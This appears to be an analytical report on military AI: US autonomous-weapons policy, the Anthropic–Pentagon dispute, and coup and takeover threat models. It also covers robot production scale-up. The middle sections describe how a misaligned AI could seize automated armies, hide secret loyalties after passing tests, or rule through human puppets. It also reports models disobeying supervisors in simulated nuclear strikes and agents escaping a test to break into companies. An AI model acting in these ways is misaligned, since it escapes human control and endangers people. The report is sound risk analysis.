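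In practice the directive works mainly through reviews. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that:

- the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator;
- its makers have tested it, or plan to test it, under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts;
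- it has protection against tampering and hacking;
- trained operators can switch its functions on and off.

A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons can skip the senior review, and so can supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by shooting at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber weapons at all.

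On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. On 24 July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update since then, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

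Bloomberg journalists read an unpublished revision of the US military's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, and described it in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility that the speed of war could require completely autonomous systems. In response, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That is hard to reconcile with automated missile defence, unless the official did not count those older systems as AI.

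### Language models and the Anthropic dispute

NSPM-11 also requires the military and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced AI models without delay. They must change their purchasing procedures to close the gap between the models they have and those available to the public, which implies that many staff were using older models. In the same month, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents that would give commanders information faster but leave targeting decisions to humans.

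Language models can also influence weapons indirectly by writing software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 describe AI assistance as a "significant force multiplier" for software development. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. These documents are better evidence of what the Pentagon permits and plans than of how soldiers use the models every day.

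Experiments give some reason to keep such models away from decisions about war. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, five language models played military or foreign policy leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues got similar results with 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. The models in both studies are old by late 2026 standards, and a model may behave differently in a real command system than in a simulation.

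The company Anthropic asked for contractual assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trump then tried to ban Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from every federal agency. Anthropic sued after Hegseth moved to classify it as a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect national security systems from foreign saboteurs.

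NSPM-11 adopts the Pentagon's position. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The government has good reason to want weapons that a supplier cannot switch off during a war, but the policy also means that an AI company would have less power to refuse if a government misused its models.

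### When might war become too fast for people?

Scharre uses the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to respond and they have to leave the decisions to machines. Machines already act faster than people can in missile defence, and he imagines this slowly spreading to more of combat. Eventually thousands of drones on each side would react to one another along an entire front while AI systems found new targets and launched missiles at them. Commanders, like coaches on the sidelines, could change the general instructions but could not intervene in individual attacks.

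His main worry is a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate as suddenly as trading algorithms have crashed stock markets. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too sharply, but armies at war have no equivalent way to pause the fighting.

Scharre thinks a battlefield singularity is several decades away. Current coordination software supports his estimate, since a battlefield singularity would need swarms that adapt to each other, and a single drone that can pick out a propane tank falls far short of that.

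Anthony King, a scholar of war, considers the full automation of war an illusion. He expects AI to process huge amounts of data and let commanders perceive the battlefield much faster and in more depth and detail. On this view, AI makes human commanders better at their jobs without replacing them.

Hill and Gerras quote King as an example of the "humans with AI" approach, which they think will fail in a fast, high-intensity war. They expect sensors and autonomous machines to require more decisions than people can make, at a pace people can't slow. To clear the backlog, officers will approve recommendations in batches, accept them with little scrutiny or change the system's settings without permission. The result would be an "illusion of human control". Frank Kendall, then secretary of the air force, said more bluntly, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

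King could be right that armies will still need people for command, and Hill and Gerras could also be right that the officer who approves a strike has little real say in it. An army might employ hundreds of thousands of people, few of whom could stop a particular attack.

The best evidence that Hill and Gerras offer is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said that there were always more targets waiting, 36,000 of them in his example. This is anonymous testimony about one system, but it suggests that people will approve a machine's choices almost automatically when there are enough of them. It is weaker evidence that people have to work this way. The pressure in these accounts came from the length of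 the list, and commanders could have asked for fewer targets or longer checks, which the crew of a warship under missile attack cannot do.

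## How could an army automated by people help an AI or a small group seize power?

An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target can still refuse to bomb his own parliament, but a machine would refuse only if its designers had built it to and nobody had since changed its instructions. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups describes four ways to seize power with military AI. The machines' command structure might give one person too much authority, the machines might be secretly loyal to somebody, an attacker might hack them, or somebody might quickly build a new force in secret. Only the first three require a military that has already deployed autonomous systems widely, though not necessarily throughout its forces.

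### An army that obeys the wrong person

A flawed command structure is the simplest of these paths because the plotter may already be in charge. The head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so a demand that machines obey that person sounds legitimate. Designers might train a system to follow both the law and its commander without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. A sitting leader who used such machines to remove limits on their power would be carrying out a self-coup, which Davidson also calls an executive coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

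One remedy would be to build machines that refuse illegal orders, but today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. A machine that could refuse would need to judge, for example, which side was right in a constitutional crisis, and commanders may not want to trust it with that decision. Forethought adds that a leader with very capable AI advisers might find a legal loophole that human soldiers would never take seriously but a machine trained on the letter of the law would accept.

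Swarms could increase the risk of a power grab because they would not need the layers of command that Scharre described to 80,000 Hours. An illegal order to 10,000 soldiers has to pass through many officers, any of whom might object, while an order to a swarm might pass through only one or two.

Machines with secret loyalties appear to obey the normal chain of command but serve someone outside it, most likely an executive at a leading AI company. Inspecting weapons when the military buys them might be too late. If the company's internal AI systems were already disloyal and arms manufacturers used them to design weapons, the disloyalty could spread to the weapons. A company far ahead of its rivals might also be the only one with enough expertise to check its own products. Researchers have trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Forethought judged in April 2025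 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect.

The military's choice of suppliers therefore matters. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin criticised the Pentagon for picking a fight with Anthropic and told its officials that all the military services use the company's AI. Most uses of a language model have nothing to do with weapons, but her remark shows how widely one supplier's AI can spread through an army before anyone has automated the fighting. The Pentagon also has other suppliers. Google signed a classified agreement with it in April 2026, according to press reports summarised by Fudan University.

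Hacking does not require a senior post or help from someone at the AI company, but the attacker would need much better cyber capabilities than the defenders. Forethought argues that an attacker could plausibly break into enough different systems at once, because AI from a single company might have designed most of them in a hurry and left them with the same weaknesses. The attacker would not have to control every machine, since disabling some of them could be enough to stop the rest of the army from intervening.

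### Building a new force

Anyone raising a private army today would need many people and a lot of time, and the government would notice. Forethought argues that AI could remove these obstacles. One project's AI systems might do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If robots also did the manufacturing, no human workers would be there to report the buildup.

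A head of state or senior officer might use military procurement to build a personal guard. The study cites projects of the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran Replicator, as an example of procurement with less oversight. But Replicator's slow deliveries suggest that light oversight would not be enough. A plotter would also need AI good enough to overcome the software and manufacturing problems that delayed the programme.

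Alternatively, the head of an AI company might dominate industry first and build weapons later. In Forethought's scenario, the company automates its own research, replaces all its employees, raises trillions of dollars and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, its chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that neutralise key military and government officials. Forethought considers it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to build weapons secretly from the start.

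Most of this build-up would happen in the open, since only the factories' conversion to weapons would have to stay hidden. The government would have time to act, but antitrust cases often take years, and in the United States a monopoly is legal if the company does not behave anti-competitively. Forethought compares the build-up with that of Britain, whose lead in the industrial revolution helped it conquer much of the world. But British industry belonged to thousands of firms and needed people to run the machines, whereas a single person might control an AI company's entire industrial base.

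The chief executive's version follows the post-AGI route. The personal guard also depends on very advanced AI, but the state would pay for it, so it is closer to the mixed case in which AGI arrives first and governments then automate their forces.

### When the plotter is an AI

A Forethought post accompanying the study says coups and AI takeover have "pretty similar threat models". Each of the four paths has a version in which a misaligned AI replaces the plotter.

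| Path | Who would stage the coup? | What would a misaligned AI do instead? | Must the military automate first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | A head of state or senior officer | Give orders in the commander's place, or advise a commander who accepts whatever it recommends | Yes |
| Secret loyalties | Probably an executive at an AI company | Pursue its own aims from inside the military's systems, after passing their tests | Yes |
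| Hacking | A small group with the best cyber capabilities | Take control of the machines from outside | Yes |
| Secret build-up | A ruler with a personal guard, or the head of a dominant AI company | Direct factories to make weapons | No |

The two cases differ most in how the AI becomes disloyal. In a coup, somebody has to give the AI a secret loyalty deliberately, and investigators might catch them. Misalignment can arise by accident during training, so there may be no culprit to find.

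In *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, a LessWrong post of 11 August 2026, Khursheed and Turner mainly argue that ordinary procurement lowers the capability an AI needs to take over, even if nobody involved in the purchase intends any harm. An AI facing human soldiers has to persuade them, defeat them or build a force of its own. Once the government has designed, bought and deployed armed machines, the AI only has to gain control of them.

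An automated army would matter most for AI systems of middling ability. An AI that could invent and manufacture better weapons would not need the army's, and a weak one could not take control of them. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk often assume an AI powerful enough to take over very easily, in many ways. An AI without that advantage would have to weigh its chances of success against the consequences of failure, and an automated army could raise those chances enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

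The argument assumes that the army's machines are easier to take over than its soldiers are to persuade, which is not obvious. Militaries have strong reasons to keep weapons under their command, and they can put different systems on separate networks or give different officers control over them. A badly designed automated army would make it much easier to seize power, but a well-designed one might hardly make it easier at all. Militaries make many of these design decisions when they buy the systems. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in the field.

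Khursheed and Turner also argue that secrecy hides early failures. Users can publish the evidence when a civilian chatbot misbehaves, but perhaps only a few officers and contractors will know when a classified weapon does. People developing similar systems elsewhere might repeat the mistake, and legislators might approve more purchases without hearing about it.

A reasonable objection to the secrecy argument is that a military has strong reasons to investigate when its own weapons don't follow orders, whether or not it tells the public. Steckler (2026), in a study of AI adoption in the US military, argues that trust will determine how widely the military uses these systems. If so, commanders who see failures should slow adoption. But secrecy can also lead other commanders to trust a system too much because they never hear how it failed. Public evidence cannot show how often this happens,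 since a successful cover-up would look the same from outside as an absence of failures. The procurement argument is therefore better supported than the secrecy argument.

### What kind of AI would have to be involved?

Narrow weapons software has no aims of its own. The radar-hunting missile that ChinaTalk describes, for example, is built only to hit its target. A fault in thousands of such missiles could cause a disaster, but the missiles would not end up in control of a country.

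An AI takeover would require a more general system than the narrow AI in the weapons. This system would have to plan over many steps, understand its own situation, and have goals that more power would help it achieve. It would also need some way to influence the weapons, such as authority to give them orders, a role in writing their software, or the trust of the people who command them. A human plotter already has the aims and the plan, so the machines can be much less capable. An army of narrow, obedient drones could therefore be enough for a coup but not for an AI takeover, unless a more capable AI gained control of it.

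Companies are starting to connect general AI models to weapons. *Automating the Kill Chain* describes a demonstration by Scout AI in which a human commander gives an order in ordinary language, and AI agents then direct ground and air robots to find a target vehicle and destroy it. The company bases its approach on vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. The demonstration shows that a general model can sit between the commander and the weapons, where its misinterpretations, or any aims of its own, would matter more than a missile's faults. It reveals little about how the system would perform in a war, because the company ran it and it involved only one target vehicle.

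General models already influence targeting in a less direct way. According to an essay in Small Wars Journal, the US military's Maven system made targeting five times faster, and adding Claude made it another ten times faster. The essay claims that the combination made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The speed increases are hard to verify and are best treated as rough. A misaligned model in this role could mislead the officers who choose targets, but it would still need those officers, or some other system, to launch the weapons.

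Bad advice from an AI might be enough for some coups, without any autonomous weapons. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers in an army that still relies on human soldiers consult the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, so the other officers stand aside.

DT Next's *Loss of control* reports that in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later admitted its models had broken into three outside organisations. These computer intrusions show that AI agents can go beyond what they are authorised to do, but not that the agents could take control of weapons or would use them to seize power.

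### Taking power and keeping it

Some coups have needed very few people. Forethought cites 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. It also cites the 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon in 1964, although it gives the year as 1963 and describes the coup as a success, when French troops restored M'ba within about two days.

A small force can seize power when everyone else does nothing. Other soldiers may fear bloodshed, believe that the plotters have popular support, or not understand what is happening until it is over. A plotter who could switch off the army's machines might therefore win without making them attack anyone. But a small force outside the plotters' control can also defeat a coup. In the Republic of the Congo in 1966, paratroopers took over part of the capital and cut its telecommunications and transport. The coup failed after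 just over 200 Cuban soldiers protected the government and its radio station. One part of an automated army might also defeat a coup if the plotters could not control it.

Holding a country takes far more than seizing it, because somebody has to police the cities, collect taxes and keep the power stations running. Jerry Rawlings, who led the 1981 coup in Ghana, stayed in power for 19 years with most of the army and civil service still working under him. A new regime that could not count on this cooperation would need enough machines to compel it across the whole country, and to keep doing so long after the initial surprise had passed.

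Those machines would also start to wear out. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises how the researchers Dubber and Lazar contrast cyber agents with physical weapons. A cyber agent can copy itself across many computers and rebuild itself after defenders remove part of it, whereas a drone runs out of fuel. Captured drones would need fuel or fresh batteries, ammunition and spare parts from the first days of fighting. If people still supplied and repaired the drones, they could refuse, work slowly or sabotage the machines.

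Robots are not yet close to taking over these jobs. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes a video that the company Foundation released in May of its humanoid robot Phantom loading a mortar. The robot moves "gingerly", even though Foundation presumably chose its best footage. Loading a mortar is also much simpler than finding a fault in a damaged engine and repairing it with whatever parts are available.

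An AI would find it very hard to supply and repair its army without people, but that does not rule out a takeover. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky counts enslaving people or forcibly containing them as defeating humanity, so an AI could win in his sense while people still repaired its drones. The AI would have to guard its mechanics and could not easily replace the specialists, but it might use pay and safety as well as threats to keep them working.

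An AI might also hide its role. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* imagines an AI that takes over one country and rules it secretly through human puppets. It then builds robots, probably including humanoids that operate machinery designed for people. According to the essay, the AI's country is most vulnerable to outside attack at this stage. Other governments would have a chance to stop the AI while it still needed human workers, a period that would depend largely on how quickly it could build robots to replace them.

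## How fast could people scale up robot production?

AI might greatly speed up robot manufacturing, but the starting point is how fast people could expand it on their own. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated this in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, making demand almost unlimited, and estimate how many robots ordinary engineers and factory workers could produce, mostly leaving out AI-directed industry and robots that build other robots. On these assumptions, they think the world could be making several million humanoids and a few hundred million drones a year about three years after demand took off.

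### What the world makes now

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Production doubling time (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | About 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months |

These are doubling times for annual production, which can grow faster or slower than the stock of robots. For example, factories installed 11% more industrial robots in 2025 than in 2024, but the number in use grew by 9%, to 5 million, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. The IFR counted slightly more than 600,000 installations in 2025 and forecasts 806,000 in 2029, so it does not expect a boom in robotic arms.

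The largest numbers in the table are a poor guide to the supply of robot workers, because most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) put 2025 sales of professional service robots, a category that includes delivery and warehouse machines, at almost 250,000.

Humanoids have the fastest growth but the least reliable trend. Production doubles every six months, and if that continued until 2031, the world would make about 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière call this extrapolation much more speculative than the others. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots cannot yet do much useful work, and this demand could run out long before factories want them in large numbers. The trend is still some evidence of future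 growth, since manufacturers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines and could make humanoids much more efficiently.

Production has kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Manufacturers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same firm's data. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which would imply a production doubling time of roughly seven months.

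The robots' uses have changed less. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or producing training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve or guide visitors in places like theme parks and shops. Counterpoint still described using humanoids in factories and warehouses as proof of concept.

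Other counts of humanoid robots differ widely. For 2025, TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives about 13,000 and CGTN (2026) about 18,000, each citing a different market research firm. The IFR counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use (Таралеж, *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, 2026). For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide, but Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites an industry report's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone.

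Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree objects to its rival AgiBot counting wheeled robots with human-like torsos, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The definition hardly matters yet for estimating how soon robots could replace workers, because even the highest count is tiny compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

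### How much faster production grows in a war

A demand shock is a sudden, very large rise in demand that makes producers expand as fast as they can. To estimate its effect, Denain and Rivière looked mainly at wars. They compared how fast annual production of a weapon or material grew before and after the shock.

American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and by a factor of 2.8 a year during it. The doubling time therefore fell from about 37 months to about 8 months. The doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor.

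| Case | Annual growth factor before | Annual growth factor after | Acceleration (after ÷ before) | Production doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
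| First-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

The study's main range is an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases it describes as most comparable. Synthetic rubber is well above this range because the industry started from almost nothing. Even with huge government funding, it took four years to build. Drones are below the range, at about 1.2, which casts some doubt on applying the range to robots, because drones are the only robots in the table.

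The drone figures may not measure the wartime boom well, though. According to the same study, production of first-person-view drones grew from artisan workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, which is hard to reconcile with growth of only 32% a year. That rate is close to the study's trend for drones of all kinds, so the row may describe the wider market, where civilian drones would hide much of the war's effect.

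The aircraft case is easier to check. American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Production therefore doubled about every nine months for five years. The growth stopped for lack of demand. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that by the spring of 1944 the factories were making more aircraft than the Allies could use, and the country began to cut production.

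Denain and Rivière multiply current growth in robot production by an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped production now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year, which would rise to 3.2 to 5.1, and they put the resulting doubling time at roughly 5 to 8 months. For arms, wheeled robots and drones, they give 10 to 16 months. Doing the same multiplication for each of these separately gives a wider range, from about 8 months for drones to about 20 months for arms.

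A demand shock for capable robots could be much larger than any of the wartime ones. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a post on the 80,000 Hours website, Todd roughly estimates that if every doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as happened with solar power, making 1,000 times as many humanoids would reduce the cost of each from about $100,000 to $10,000. A robot at that price that worked day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance and electricity, so investors would have a strong reason to fund more factories. But wartime governments could also order whole industries to change what they made, which a company selling robots cannot do. Denain and Rivière therefore don't know whether their historical cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

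### Factories and workers

New factories would take time to open even with unlimited money, and until they opened, production could not grow much faster than it does now. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, and assembling a car is fairly similar to assembling a humanoid robot. The study estimates that a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months if money were no object, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

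Western manufacturers could save time by converting car plants. Ford converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, and the study gives 6 to 10 months for a complete refit of an American assembly plant. Conversion would help less in China, where building from scratch is about as quick.

Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space needed to make robots on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by the US company Agility Robotics. RoboFab is meant to make 10,000 humanoids a year. If it reaches 60% of that, it would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, similar to the number of cars a car plant makes per square foot. Making 10 million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The US aircraft industry had more than that by the end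 of 1943, with 175 million square feet of factory space, including engine and propeller plants.

The estimate depends heavily on RoboFab's production target. The factory currently makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year, and even at 500, the same output would need 12 times as much space. Low demand may explain much of the gap between the target and current production, but nobody has yet shown that a humanoid factory can be as productive as a car plant.

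Finding workers looks manageable. The study estimates 40,000 people to build the 20 factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Most of the jobs would not need advanced skills, so companies could train people while building the factories. But the estimate for operators could be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same ratio of staff to floor space, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière expect large factories to need far fewer people per square foot. That is reasonable but unproven for humanoids.

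### The gears that limit humanoids

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. The tightest constraint is precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer lowers the speed and raises the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

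The study's humanoid design uses six planetary reducers, a strong type suited to joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of either type would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. The limit for quadrupeds is about 750,000 a year. These figures assume that every suitable reducer in the world goes into that one kind of robot. The practical limits are lower because other industries would keep buying reducers. Humanoids with more dexterous hands would also need more reducers each.

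Manufacturers could expand the supply of reducers considerably. Reducers need micrometre precision, rather than the nanometre precision of computer chips, and their production doesn't require clean rooms. Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting lower profit margins than the established Japanese suppliers. According to the study, a fourfold increase by 2030 is a reasonable minimum even without a shock, and a shock could bring a 10- to 30-fold increase, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

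More reducers would not be enough on their own. The world's current supply of torque sensors would support only 1.25 million humanoids a year, as would its supply of high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position. Its supply of servo motors would support about 4.5 million. According to the study, these estimates are probably too low because public data are poor. New designs could also run into shortages that the study's component counts miss. According to Таралеж, Elon Musk has said that almost every component of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is new and has no supply chain yet.

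### Three years after a shock

To put dates on their estimates, Denain and Rivière suppose that the demand shock comes at the end of 2027. This is an illustration rather than a prediction. They assume that humanoid production will have reached about 200,000 a year by then, which looks realistic so far. Production in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of 64,000, and if it doubled every nine months from then on, it would pass 200,000 a year in late 2027.

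| Annual production rate at the end of 2030 | From historical growth rates alone | Achievable, allowing for factories and parts | More ambitious | Would need unusual luck or a very large expansion of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million (central estimate) | 20 million |
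| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Accounting for factories and parts lowers the study's estimates for humanoids and quadrupeds, because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. That would leave only about two years of rapid production before the end of 2030. Drone production would start to rise sooner, but if it accelerated only by the factor of 1.2 from the drone case, it would reach about 95 million a year, slightly below the lowest estimate in the table.

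Todd is much more optimistic about humanoids. The world's car factories make about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If companies converted these factories to make 80-kilogram robots and kept half of that capacity by weight, they could make roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. This is a useful upper bound on what the heavy machinery might allow, but a robot's weight is a poor guide to how hard it is to make. A billion humanoids would need about 2,000 times the current supply of planetary reducers, which car factories do not make. Todd says that some other input might become the bottleneck, and that scaling up without the car factories would probably take much longer. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, it would take 17 years to reach a billion.

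Ordinary market forecasts are far lower because they do not assume a shock. Smart Analytics Global, the research firm behind WAM's figures, expects annual shipments of half a million humanoids by 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives almost the same number. Bank of America predicts 1.2 million. Even the study's "achievable" range for humanoids therefore requires something, such as a government, that could push demand well above what the industry expects. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Questions by exmateriae* shows a 60% chance that some state or organisation will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031, though only 21 people had made a forecast.

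### Why drones can grow sooner

Small drones are much simpler than humanoids. They have no arm or leg joints to drive, so the shortage of precision reducers doesn't limit their production. In the study's forecast, propellers, and possibly chips, eventually become the main constraint, but propellers are much easier to mass-produce than reducers. People can also assemble drones in workshops while larger factories are still under construction.

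First-person-view drones appeared at the front in Ukraine in 2023 because the army was short of artillery shells. By January 2026, more than 160 Ukrainian companies, from large factories to small teams, had the combined capacity to make over 8 million a year, according to the country's security council in *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). The government's first public plan had been for 1 million drones a year, as President Volodymyr Zelensky recalled in TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*.

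Ukraine's actual drone output is less certain. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) cites independent analysts who put it at about 4 million in 2025 and expect 5 to 6 million in 2026. Zelensky claimed 10 million a year, and a serving soldier and former member of parliament quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) expects 8 to 9 million first-person-view drones alone.

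Estimates of growth vary just as much. The head of an arms industry council said that production tripled in 2025, according to Novyny.LIVE's *110 миллиардов на дроны* (2026). In October 2026 the defence ministry reported almost 3.7 times as many deliveries as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). That would imply a doubling time of about six months, but the ministry's figure covers only what its procurement agency bought. The analysts' figures imply growth of 25% to 50% in 2026, or a doubling time of roughly 20 to 37 months.

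Ukrainian officials have a reason to cite large numbers because they want allies to pay for more drones. A deputy defence minister told NATO lawmakers that the country could make 20 million drones a year with enough foreign funding. If the analysts are right about output and the security council is right about capacity, Ukraine could already make more drones than anyone is paying for.

A country at war could therefore build an enormous drone force within a few years, before AGI and without any advance in robotics. In 2025, Ukraine made about 330,000 drones a month. One month's production, if stockpiled, would be a formidable arsenal for anyone who could take control of it. But most small drones still need a pilot, and the US Army's shortage of qualified pilots shows that drone production can outpace pilot training. Attack drones are also usually destroyed when they hit their targets, so a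 country that makes millions a year may have far fewer at any one time.

Ground robots, which would be more useful for occupying a city or moving supplies, are much further behind. The Metaculus page puts Ukraine's total at 15,000 uncrewed ground vehicles in 2025, with 30,000 expected in 2026. Its forecasters gave a 25% chance that Russian or Ukrainian forces would deploy a million of these vehicles in a single year before 2031. They gave a 40% chance that any country's armed forces would deploy 5,000 quadrupeds in an active conflict zone before 2031, although manufacturers worldwide made 16 times that number in 2025. A force built before AGI would probably have many machines that can attack from the air but few that can guard a building or repair a power station.

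## How quickly could robots double once AI runs industry?

At its 2025 growth rate of 9%, the stock of industrial robots doubles about every eight years. Growth could be much faster if AI systems ran industry and robots did the manual work, because new factories would no longer need human workers and much of their output would be more robots and factories.

The robot doubling time determines how much time governments would have to react. Over five years, a stock of robots that doubles every two years grows about sixfold, one that doubles every year grows 32-fold, and one that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold. Researchers have estimated the doubling time from the capital that factories own, from the time a robot takes to earn back its price, and from official tables of what each industry buys from the others.

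### Factories that make factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note for Forethought, starts by estimating how long American factories take to produce their own value. A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion of new factories and machines a year takes one year. For 2022, the note puts the physical capital of US manufacturing at $5.4 trillion and its value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) at $2.6 trillion a year. Dividing capital by value added gives about 2.1 years.

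The note gives both sums in billions of dollars when they should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), which reprints data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the value added at about $2.7 trillion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a copy of the Bureau's capital figures, lists about $1 trillion for hotels and restaurants alone, so the country's factories cannot be worth only $5.4 billion. The note's summary table also inverts the ratio, dividing value added by capital, which gives a growth rate of 0.48 a year instead of a doubling time. Neither error affects the estimate, and using $2.7 trillion only lowers it to 2.0 years.

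However, 2.1 years is a payback time, which is how long the original factories would take to produce their own value if the new ones stood idle. If the new factories start producing at once and all their output goes into building more, growth compounds. The doubling time is then 2.1 years multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), or 1.4 years.

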